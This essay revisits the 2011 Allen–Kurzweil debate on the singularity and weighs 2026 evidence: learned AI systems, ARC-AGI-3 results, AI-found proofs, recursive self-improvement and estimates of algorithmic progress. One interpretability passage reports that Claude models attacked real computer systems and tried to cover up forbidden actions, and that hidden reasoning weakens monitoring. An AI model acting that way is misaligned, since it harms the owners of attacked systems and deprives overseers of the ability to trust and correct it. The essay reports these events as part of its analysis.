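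In *The Complexity Brake*, Kling thought that cancer research and macroeconomics had run into the same problem. One reader objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another replied that Newton had uncovered complexity nobody had known was there. Both seem right. Newton's laws left physicists with centuries of new questions, but they also let people calculate planetary orbits, and people who want to build something care mostly about what a discovery lets them calculate.

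A brake also slows progress without stopping it, so the date depends on how much is left to understand. If understanding the brain meant working through a series of levels, with the first taking two years and each later one taking 50 per cent longer than the one before, five levels would take about 26 years and six about 42. Allen and Greaves were writing 34 years before 2045, so on these made-up numbers they would be right only if the brain had at least six levels. They didn't estimate how much was left to understand or how fast research was advancing. AI Impacts made much the same criticism, that without comparable measures of progress, a reader can't tell whether slow progress towards a distant goal will miss a particular date.

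The second route, copying, was supposed to make understanding unnecessary. Allen and Greaves replied that a scan records how the parts of a brain are arranged, while a working model must also include how each part behaves. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, saw no reason why scanners could not capture behaviour too, and cited functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks activity in a living brain. But each point in such an image combines the activity of many thousands of neurons.

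The economist Robin Hanson agreed in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* that understanding how the brain is organised would be slow, and for that reason he expected people to copy brains before they understood them. He thought a copy could leave out most of the chemistry, because the brain processes signals robustly. His argument is coherent, but attempts to copy the brain have a poor record so far. Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain* recalls a 2009 talk in which the neuroscientist Henry Markram said he could simulate an entire human brain on supercomputers within ten years, which nobody has yet done.

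Allen and Greaves dismissed the third route because AI research seemed so far from the goal. IBM's Watson program had beaten the champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but the science writer Matt Ridley reported that Allen thought its knowledge was brittle and confined to its own domain. Allen and Greaves expected the complexity brake to apply to this route too, because they assumed that designing a mind would first require knowing how minds work.

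### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied the following week in *Kurzweil responds*. He began by complaining that Allen had borrowed the title of Kurzweil's own book, apparently without having read it.

Allen and Greaves had pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics and could stop holding. Kurzweil compared it with the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. He thought that individual technology projects were similarly unpredictable, while overall measures of price and capacity followed smooth curves. He also repeated his view that when one approach reaches its limits, researchers find another.

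The comparison works only where a total is the sum of many small, separate contributions. The random variation in such a total, relative to its size, shrinks with the square root of the number of contributions. It is around 1 per cent with 10,000 equal contributions, but around 50 per cent with four. The price of computing depends on a great many small engineering improvements, so it may well behave like a gas. Understanding the mind could depend on a few insights, in which case a forecaster can infer very little from the average about when the last one will arrive.

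Kurzweil also returned to the small size of the genome, which he had already used against Lanier. If every circuit in the brain had its own design, he said, the full design would need hundreds of trillions of bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, or nearly five bytes. Yet the design has to fit in the genome's tens of millions of bytes, so the brain must be highly repetitive. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognising units built to much the same plan. In his reply to Lanier, he said the finished brain exceeds its design by a factor of a million, counting connections alone, but in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* he made it a billion.

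The biologist PZ Myers (2010) had already attacked the inference in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each of its pyramidal neurons was also "as unique as a snowflake". He wrote that these differences matter and that the genome does not specify them, because they develop as cells interact with one another and with the world. Kurzweil accepted that experience adds a great deal of information, and said the same was true of AI systems.

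Another gap in the argument is that a short description can be very hard to find, and hard to understand once found. The rules of Go fit on a page, and people have been studying their consequences for more than two thousand years. The brain's design would fit on a memory stick, but that doesn't limit how long people will take to find it.

Still, the genome argument makes it plausible that a fairly small set of instructions for growing and learning, given enough experience, can produce something far more complicated than itself. If so, people could build an AI without writing out the finished product, and perhaps without understanding it.

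Kurzweil himself denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He wrote that researchers would need to learn in detail how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, and could then use what they learned to build intelligent systems. He noted in passing that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, and he hoped that brain science would speed it up. So in 2011 both sides expected brain science to make an important contribution, but they disagreed about how fast it would come.

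### Learning in place of design

The systems of 2026 came from the third route, but their makers did not design a mind in the sense Allen and Greaves meant. They chose a learning procedure and an objective, and training produced the program.

A language model, for example, is a network that developers first train to predict text. They choose the network's general shape and set its adjustable numbers at random. Then they give it a passage with the next word hidden, and it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the correct word. The error is 0 when *p* is 100 per cent, 2.3 when it is 10 per cent and 4.6 when it is 1 per cent.

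Next, the computer works out how the error would change if each number in the network were slightly larger. It then shifts every number a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, each number *w* becomes *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the average error over a batch of passages and *η* is a small step size that the developers choose. The computer repeats this over trillions of words.

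No one has to explain to the model what a verb is. Correctly finishing the sentence "The capital of Peru is" requires a stored fact, and finishing a column of sums is easier for a network that can add, so reducing the error tends to produce both the knowledge and the skill. Later, developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, and use a similar procedure to strengthen whatever ways of working led to correct answers. Evolution produced human intelligence in a similarly blind way, as Chalmers had pointed out, though it took much longer.

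A bare-bones program for training a language model fits in a few hundred lines of code that people understand. The network it produces can contain billions of numbers that people did not write and mostly cannot explain.

Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". This premise is false as a general claim about intelligent software, because developers have trained systems to translate, write programs and prove theorems without having a scientific theory of how people do these things. The systems are not detailed copies of the brain either. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb said that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

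This was unexpected at the time. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that printed extracts from both men's essays, judged Allen the more realistic. It warned Kurzweil that programming a rough imitation of networks of neurons, then vastly expanding it to reach human-level intelligence, was "a dead end trap" that would waste many billions of dollars. Within about a year, enlarged networks of very crude artificial neurons had begun to beat other methods at recognising speech and images, and companies have been vastly expanding them since.

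Much of the 2011 argument survives. Hardware still needed software, and for years nobody knew what to run on a machine like Sequoia. People also had to invent the learning procedures, and they did so at irregular intervals, much as Allen and Greaves said discoveries occur. The complexity brake may apply to that work too, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert has since argued. How fast the procedures have improved has to be measured, and the fact that they take only a few hundred lines of code doesn't show that the next few hundred will be easy to find.

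As a claim about brain science, the complexity brake has held up well. Besides the claim in its title, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* argues that scientists are unlikely to explain everything that even the simplest worm's nervous system does in the foreseeable future. Some neuroscientists now want to adopt the engineers' approach. The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* proposes training large models on recordings from many species and brain regions, in the hope that the models will help uncover the principles of brain function. The result might instead be another system that predicts well but that nobody understands.

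### The objection that something essential is missing

Skeptics today rarely argue that AI must wait for neuroscience. More often, they argue that present designs lack some ability that no amount of further training of the same kind will supply. The two abilities they cite repeatedly are learning on the job and generalising from few examples. A new employee makes mistakes, hears about them and is much more useful after six months. A company normally stops changing a model's parameters before putting it to work, so although the model can keep notes, it starts each new task with the same network. A language model also trains on trillions of words, more than a thousand times as many as anyone hears in a lifetime, whereas people pick up many skills after a handful of tries.

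This version of the objection improves on the old one because it can be tested. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has done more than anyone to make that possible by devising ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which the problems are new to the test-taker and stored knowledge is of little help. The first two versions consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, infers the rule, and applies it to another grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version in May 2025.

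*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the latest annual competition on those puzzles. The winning entry scored 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner, and three other teams passed 85 per cent. All the winning programs can run offline, so none of them simply passed the puzzles to a big company's model.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and tests something closer to the abilities that skeptics say are missing. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the earlier puzzles measured a passive kind of intelligence, while the new test requires a system to adapt as it goes. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system is given a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. It gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to learn what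 its actions do by trying them.

The scoring rewards quick learning. It compares the number of actions a system uses on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A system scores 100 per cent only if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so it cannot reach that score by trying every possible action.

People could solve all the games at launch, and the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. The scores then rose very fast:

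| Date (2026) | Model | ARC Prize's setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 95.35% (public games) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported the November score of 70.3 per cent, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

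The gap between the last two columns has led to a dispute about what the test measures. A harness is the software around a model that determines what it sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep, and that the September run with it cost $26,000. With OpenAI's own harness, the same model scored 99.9 per cent. Constantin (2026) attributes Astra's score to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

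A harness built by Zeng and colleagues shows what such software can contribute. It has the model write the rules of the game as a program, test that program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves before making them. With no change to the network, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33 per cent to 95.35 per cent, counting a second attempt at the games that had gone badly.

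So people supplied part of the method, and a skeptic can fairly say that the model had not worked out for itself how to learn like a scientist. But the harness contains no knowledge of any particular game. It is also software, and the forecast requires only that some software can do the job, whether the ability is in the trained network or in the code around it. The standard scores have also been catching up. A model in September did far better with ARC Prize's own harness than the best model of July, as Sutton's account of how built-in human methods lose their advantage would predict.

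The ARC-AGI-3 scores rule out a strong form of the objection, which held that today's methods could never master an unfamiliar situation as efficiently as a person. That was a reasonable belief in March 2026, about six months before the scores. But the scores do not show that present systems can learn on the job. An ARC-AGI-3 game is short and self-contained, and the system finds out whether it has finished a level, whereas a job lasts for years and often nobody can say exactly what counts as doing it well.

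### Mathematics without a theory of mathematicians

Another supposed limit was that a trained network could recombine what people have written but could not discover anything that matters. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a proof that nobody has found cannot be in the training data.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July someone using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao observed that the counterexample was extremely quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In October OpenAI's models proved the local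 smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published a computer-checked version alongside the ordinary proof, as described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was settled in November with AI's help.

A list of successes leaves out the failures. According to Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and it solved or made progress on 372, or about one in eleven. That is a remarkable result for open problems, but the model made no progress on most of them.

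Nobody had to explain how mathematicians come up with ideas before building a machine that could reach similar results. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal raised a different objection to the race. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them was only a proxy for what mathematicians want, which is understanding. Allen and Greaves had assumed that understanding must come before the machine, while the medallists worry that it may not come afterwards either.

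Mathematics is also unusually well suited to machine learning because a computer can check a formal proof without human judgment, which gives developers a clear training objective. These results are strong evidence that machine learning can produce original work where success is easy to check, but much weaker evidence that it can do so where success is harder to check.

### Patel's answers to his critics

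The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts much of the objection but still expects superintelligence by 2030. In November 2026 he published an essay on recursive self-improvement, and a reader who used AI every day at work told him that what he described was "not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) largely agreed. He had been arguing for a year and a half that missing learning abilities make the models less productive, and he said they were still worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 could not work as his video editor, even though it could solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

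He answered that the missing abilities need not come first. Like mathematics, AI research has many results that a computer can measure, so AI could become very good at it while remaining poor at other work. Better AI research would then produce systems that are better in general. He pointed out that GPT-6 is also narrow in some ways, yet it does nearly everything much better than GPT-3 did. He expected a system one or two generations after GPT-6 to be good enough at research to make that much progress in a single year, and the resulting systems to be generally capable in the way people are. This is a version of Chalmers's narrow self-improver in which the narrow ability is machine-learning research.

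Cindy Wu replied online that he had skipped the hard part. A system can improve a score only after someone has defined it, and most of the work of building general AI is turning vague ideas into measures that a system can't cheat. A measure that describes something well often stops doing so once people or programs start aiming for it.

Patel offered several measures that he thought would remain reliable, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how quickly a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that good learning methods tend to be useful well beyond the task they were made for. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be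 good at predicting text and generating images.

The point about methods spreading is well supported by the history, although people remember the methods that spread and forget the ones that didn't. His measures are less convincing. Prediction of unseen text improved enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-6, yet by his own account GPT-6 still cannot edit his videos, so that score can rise a long way without the missing ability appearing. The test about general relativity would be hard to cheat, but models would probably all fail it until one passed, which gives researchers little guidance along the way. New video games are the best of the four measures, because they test something close to the missing ability and give a graded score. However, ARC-AGI-3 also uses new games, and models are already near its maximum score.

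So Wu's objection stands for learning on the job, since nobody has yet produced a measure of it that is both easy to apply and trustworthy. But Patel needs only a measure good enough for trial and error to work, not a complete theory of learning, and trial and error has already produced abilities that nobody knew how to specify.

### Builders who do not understand what they have built

Even the companies that make these systems do not fully understand them. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of the company's interpretability research, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network. The team's main project was once to explain networks completely, by breaking each one down into parts that people can understand and describing how those parts work together to produce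 the model's behavior.

On 3 December 2026 the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason for the change was urgency. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read a model's written reasoning may miss more. Another reason was that a complete account of the models' mechanisms had proved difficult to reach. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains.

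Unlike neuroscientists, these researchers can read every number in the network, stop it partway through a computation, change one value and run it again as often as they like. In effect, they start with the perfect scan that Cannon hoped for. An exact copy of a network works as well as the original, which supports his view that copying does not require understanding. But the perfect scan has not given anyone a full explanation, and Allen and Greaves were right on that point.

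Lindsey's team has had more success with partial methods, such as translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models as they work, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

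## How much of AI's progress has come from better software

Kurzweil charted the price of computing but had no similar chart for software. Researchers have since found a way to measure software progress in the same units as hardware. They choose a level of performance, such as a test score, and work out how much training compute it takes to reach that level each year. They count compute in arithmetic operations, which don't depend on the speed or price of the chips, so if fewer operations are needed, the software must have improved.

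### Measuring a gain

Suppose a training method needs 9 × 10²¹ operations to reach a certain score, and a newer method needs only 3 × 10²¹. The newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3, because switching to it helps as much as tripling the compute. In symbols, the gain is the number *f* such that the new method does as well with *C*/*f* operations as the old method does with *C*. If the next year brings another factor of 3, the total gain is 9 and software is improving by a factor of 3 per year. Forecasters often multiply a company's real compute by the gain and call the product effective compute.

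In practice, software's contribution is harder to isolate. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 on training GPT-2, an early language model. A program called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less, but part of that drop comes from cheaper chips. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests a rough breakdown: a factor of 6 from hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program more closely to the machine, and 8 from better training text. The last three multiply to 100, which would be software's share. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit software with a factor of 700 over the same seven years, though they compare the models' errors at predicting text instead of their test scores. The two estimates are equivalent to yearly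 factors of 1.9 and 2.5, a difference that compounds to sevenfold over the period.

### The estimates

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3, and people usually round the 2.7 to 3. This compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold over the whole period, whereas Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, gives 32-fold in a decade.

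Anson Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, led that study and has since become less sure of it. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he collected the later estimates, including those by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and by Scher (2025), and added his own judgement. He also recalculated the 2024 study's interval with newer data, which made it much wider. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave a central figure of 6.

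| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 (across model families) |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's judgement), 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho's figure of 10 is higher than his old one partly because it covers all of training, while the 2024 study covered only the first stage, text prediction. Much of the recent improvement has come from later stages, in which models train on problems. On some tests, the early models trained this way did as well as if their makers had used ten times the compute. But companies publish very little about how much compute those stages take. Ho thinks the evidence as a whole is "pretty shoddy" and admits that his own number is somewhat arbitrary.

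His interval is wide enough to support very different forecasts. Over three years, a 2-fold annual gain compounds to 8-fold, and a 50-fold annual gain to 125,000-fold. Official and academic writers use different parts of the range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60.

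Software has also made models cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites a study of how fast the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen, which attributes a factor of about 1.3 a year to hardware and about 3 to software. The software figure matches the 2024 estimate, but Byrnes thinks this is a coincidence. He attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. This improves the small model but doesn't make the large one cheaper to train.

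### Two methods and their faults

Ho calls the simpler method "lines on a graph". A researcher picks a level of capability, plots the models that have reached it with less and less compute over time, and measures how steeply the line falls. Usually only a handful of models fit, so one odd pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, a year of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

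The other method fits an equation to a large number of models at once. The 2024 study used

*L* = *E* + *A*/(*pN*)ᵅ + *B*/(*qD*)ᵝ

where *L* is a model's error at predicting text, *E* is the part of the error that no model can remove, *N* is how many adjustable numbers the network has, and *D* is how much text it trains on. The quantities *p* and *q* stand for the quality of the software. If *q* doubles, a model learns as much from a given amount of text as it would once have learned from twice as much. The study assumed that *p* and *q* grow exponentially with time, and looked for the growth rates that fitted the data best.

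Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that this equation gives every company the same software on a given date. But some companies have better methods than others, and they know this when they decide how much data to use. A company with excellent methods may stop at a modest amount because it is already ahead, while a rival with poor methods uses far more and does no better. Someone who compares the two will conclude that data hardly helps. The equation will then attribute the improvement to the passage of time, which it counts as better software.

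There is some evidence that this happened. In controlled experiments, where the software stays the same, the exponent β is about 0.37, but the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. The rate of software progress is calculated by dividing by β, so Whitfill first guessed that the study had overstated the rate by a factor of about nine. Correcting for that would reduce a gain of 3 times a year to about 1.13 times. He warned that the experiments differ from the study in many other ways, and the study had attributed the gap to the size of the models in its data. The study could also have understated the rate, if the companies with the best methods tend to have the most data. In his simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year could be estimated at 93 per cent or 16.5 per cent, depending on which pattern held.

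Companies differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute, and a single curve for the whole industry hides nearly all of this variation. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times more out of a given amount of compute than others. Even within one company, after adjusting for release dates, a model near the top of the efficiency range was typically 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

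*A Rosetta Stone* avoids part of the problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They estimated the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes that share a training recipe, so better software could not explain the difference. In their equation, capability is *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the software. They found that *k* was about 0.168 and that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

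The weak point is *k*, which comes from three families of Meta's Llama models with four members each. The estimate is 4 times a year using only the Llama 2 family and 20 times a year using only Llama 3.1. The equation also assumes that *k* never changes, so better software is equivalent to the same multiple of compute for a university laboratory as for OpenAI. Ho and colleagues said they did not have enough data to test this assumption.

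### Testing the inventions one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace software progress to specific inventions. If software really became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, the gains from individual inventions should together account for the increase. To measure those gains, they trained their own models with and without the main inventions.

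They began with a small transformer of 3.6 million adjustable numbers. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the network needed to reach a fixed error. Most of the inventions turned out to be worth less than a factor of two:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a manageable range | 1.87 |
| A better rule for adjusting the numbers during training | 1.67 |
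| A better way of marking the position of each word | 1.44 |
| A newer formula for the output of each unit | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for shrinking the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

Gains like these also do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older design with the transformer, and got a factor of 21.7. When they compared the complete modern model directly with the older design, the gain was only a factor of 7.9. They suggest an analogy with cars, in which a Model T engine may perform worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Judging the modern engine by that test would overstate its contribution, and testing the gearbox the same way would repeat the mistake.

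For changes the team could not easily test, published figures suggest a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each word, up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Even if all the gains multiplied together, the total would be about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

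The paper argues that most of the missing factor comes from improvements whose value depends on how much compute a developer has. If so, the number *f* in the definition of a compute-equivalent gain is not a constant.

The most important case is the transformer. Before 2017 the usual design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can use all the earlier words directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

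The reason is that the two curves have different slopes. Excluding the error that nothing can remove, the LSTM's error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067, and the transformer's to the power −0.093. With this difference, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute more than doubles its advantage. The team also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked most of the later refinements. The slopes were almost identical, so those refinements help a large developer about as much as a small one.

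The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between network size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger network. Their formula called for a network 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much text for a hundredfold increase in compute. In 2022, a team at Google DeepMind, using a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow about tenfold for the same increase. The mistake wasted little compute at the scale of the original experiments, but it wasted much more as models grew.

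When the paper's estimates are extended to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, and everything else the paper includes for 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, so the paper calculates shares using logarithms, which count every doubling equally. The total is 11.7 doublings. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains both depend on scale, account for 10.4 of them, or 88 per cent.

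So the reconstruction is still 6.5 times short of 22,000. Better data, smaller inventions that nobody tested, or errors in either number could explain the gap. An earlier version of the paper gave a total above 20,000, at a larger amount of compute, and commentators still quote that figure. At 10¹⁶ operations, which is tiny by current standards, the paper estimates that a decade of software progress gave perhaps a factor of 20, less than Moore's law delivered.

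This also means that a figure such as 3 times a year doesn't measure how fast researchers come up with ideas, because part of it comes from old ideas that improve efficiency more as compute grows. Suppose companies kept training the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute, and nobody invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency would still appear to grow by about 63 per cent a year if measured against an LSTM, but would stay at a constant factor of 2 if measured against an ordinary transformer. Both results would be correct, since efficiency gains are measured relative to a baseline.

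### How far to trust small experiments

The paper's central result depends on a very long extrapolation, and a curve that is straight over the measured range may bend beyond it. The team's largest runs used around 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations, so reaching 2023 levels of compute meant extending the curves by a factor of at least ten thousand. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" and says the project was short of compute. The final experiments took three days on eight chips of a type that Nvidia launched in 2017.

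Small errors in the slopes also change the estimated total gain a great deal. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the curves fixed to the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations, the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and nobody has put the same effort into LSTMs.

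The conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes produced most of the progress is better supported than the estimate of total progress. It held in all of these tests, and some of the omitted evidence strengthens it. The paper treats the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, though they disagree widely about its size. One estimates a gain of 7 times at 10²² operations, and the other estimates 20 times at 10²⁰.

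It is less clear why so many of the important inventions are of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because their employers were buying more chips every year and wanted methods that could use them. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, the same people might have looked for other kinds of methods, and we can't tell from the historical record what they would have found.

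### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025) offers a rival explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, arguing that most of the improvement came from better training data. Forecasters split progress into compute and a remainder, which they call "algorithmic progress." Millidge thinks this label is misleading because much of the remainder is better data. Early developers trained models on raw web pages, while later ones filter the web heavily, pay experts to write examples and problems, and generate large amounts of text with other models. Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars.

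Training on text from other models can produce very large apparent gains. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the original model, so this appears to be a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model recipes. They took one published recipe and one published collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest contained pages chosen by a program trained to predict which ones would improve a model. They scored the models on ten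 fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes were worth a factor of 3.7.

Multiplying those factors gives 44, but here too the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The newest recipe on the newest data beat the oldest combination by 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15. That yearly figure is about half the commonly quoted 3 times. We would expect this gap if much of the progress appears only at larger scales, although the choice of tests could also explain it.

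The experiment probably overstates the importance of better data. Filtering out poor text helps a small network a lot because its capacity is limited, but a large network can absorb almost any text and may do better with more of it, even at lower average quality. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering stopped helping once there was enough compute. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements to the models kept large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and were never meant to save compute. A test on small models captures almost none of that benefit.

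Some of the newest progress combines better algorithms and better data so thoroughly that it is no longer useful to ask how much each contributed. Learning from rewards was an advance in algorithms, but Millidge notes that it began to work partly because earlier training on better data had made models good enough to earn a reward occasionally. The division matters less to the dispute between singularity forecasters and their critics than to the people training the models, because data is part of AI software in the broad sense. But data has its own limits, since better filters can extract only so much from the same web pages, and experts write slowly.

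### Counting software and hardware together

Among the most capable models, most of the progress has come from more compute. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first year of their data, a version of Meta's Llama, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. Software improvements common to the whole industry had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5, and the extra compute alone could account for the entire rise in the top score. Software mattered much more for reaching an older standard with less compute. The compute that a major developer needed for a modest score fell by a factor of 50.

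Those data end in March 2025 and come from a test of knowledge and reasoning that suits large models. Later progress depended less on bigger training runs. According to Epoch AI's research page *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 was clearly more capable, so more training compute can't explain the improvement.

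Lanier's claim that programmers do not write much better software as computers get faster is therefore wrong about AI. Even the low estimates show substantial improvement, and the middle ones roughly match the growth of hardware. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A forecast that extrapolates only from chips leaves out a source of progress that is roughly as important. But the critics can fairly object to how forecasters now account for software.

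*From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies the growth rates of hardware, spending and software to get effective compute that grows about tenfold a year. This is a reasonable description of the past, when all three rose together, provided that nobody counts the same gain twice, which Byrnes suspects people do. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it uses drops from 60 to 40 per cent, until its engineers get it back to 60. The engineers can fairly claim a 1.5-fold software gain. But an outsider who has already counted all the new chips at 60 per cent would count that gain twice by multiplying by 1.5 again.

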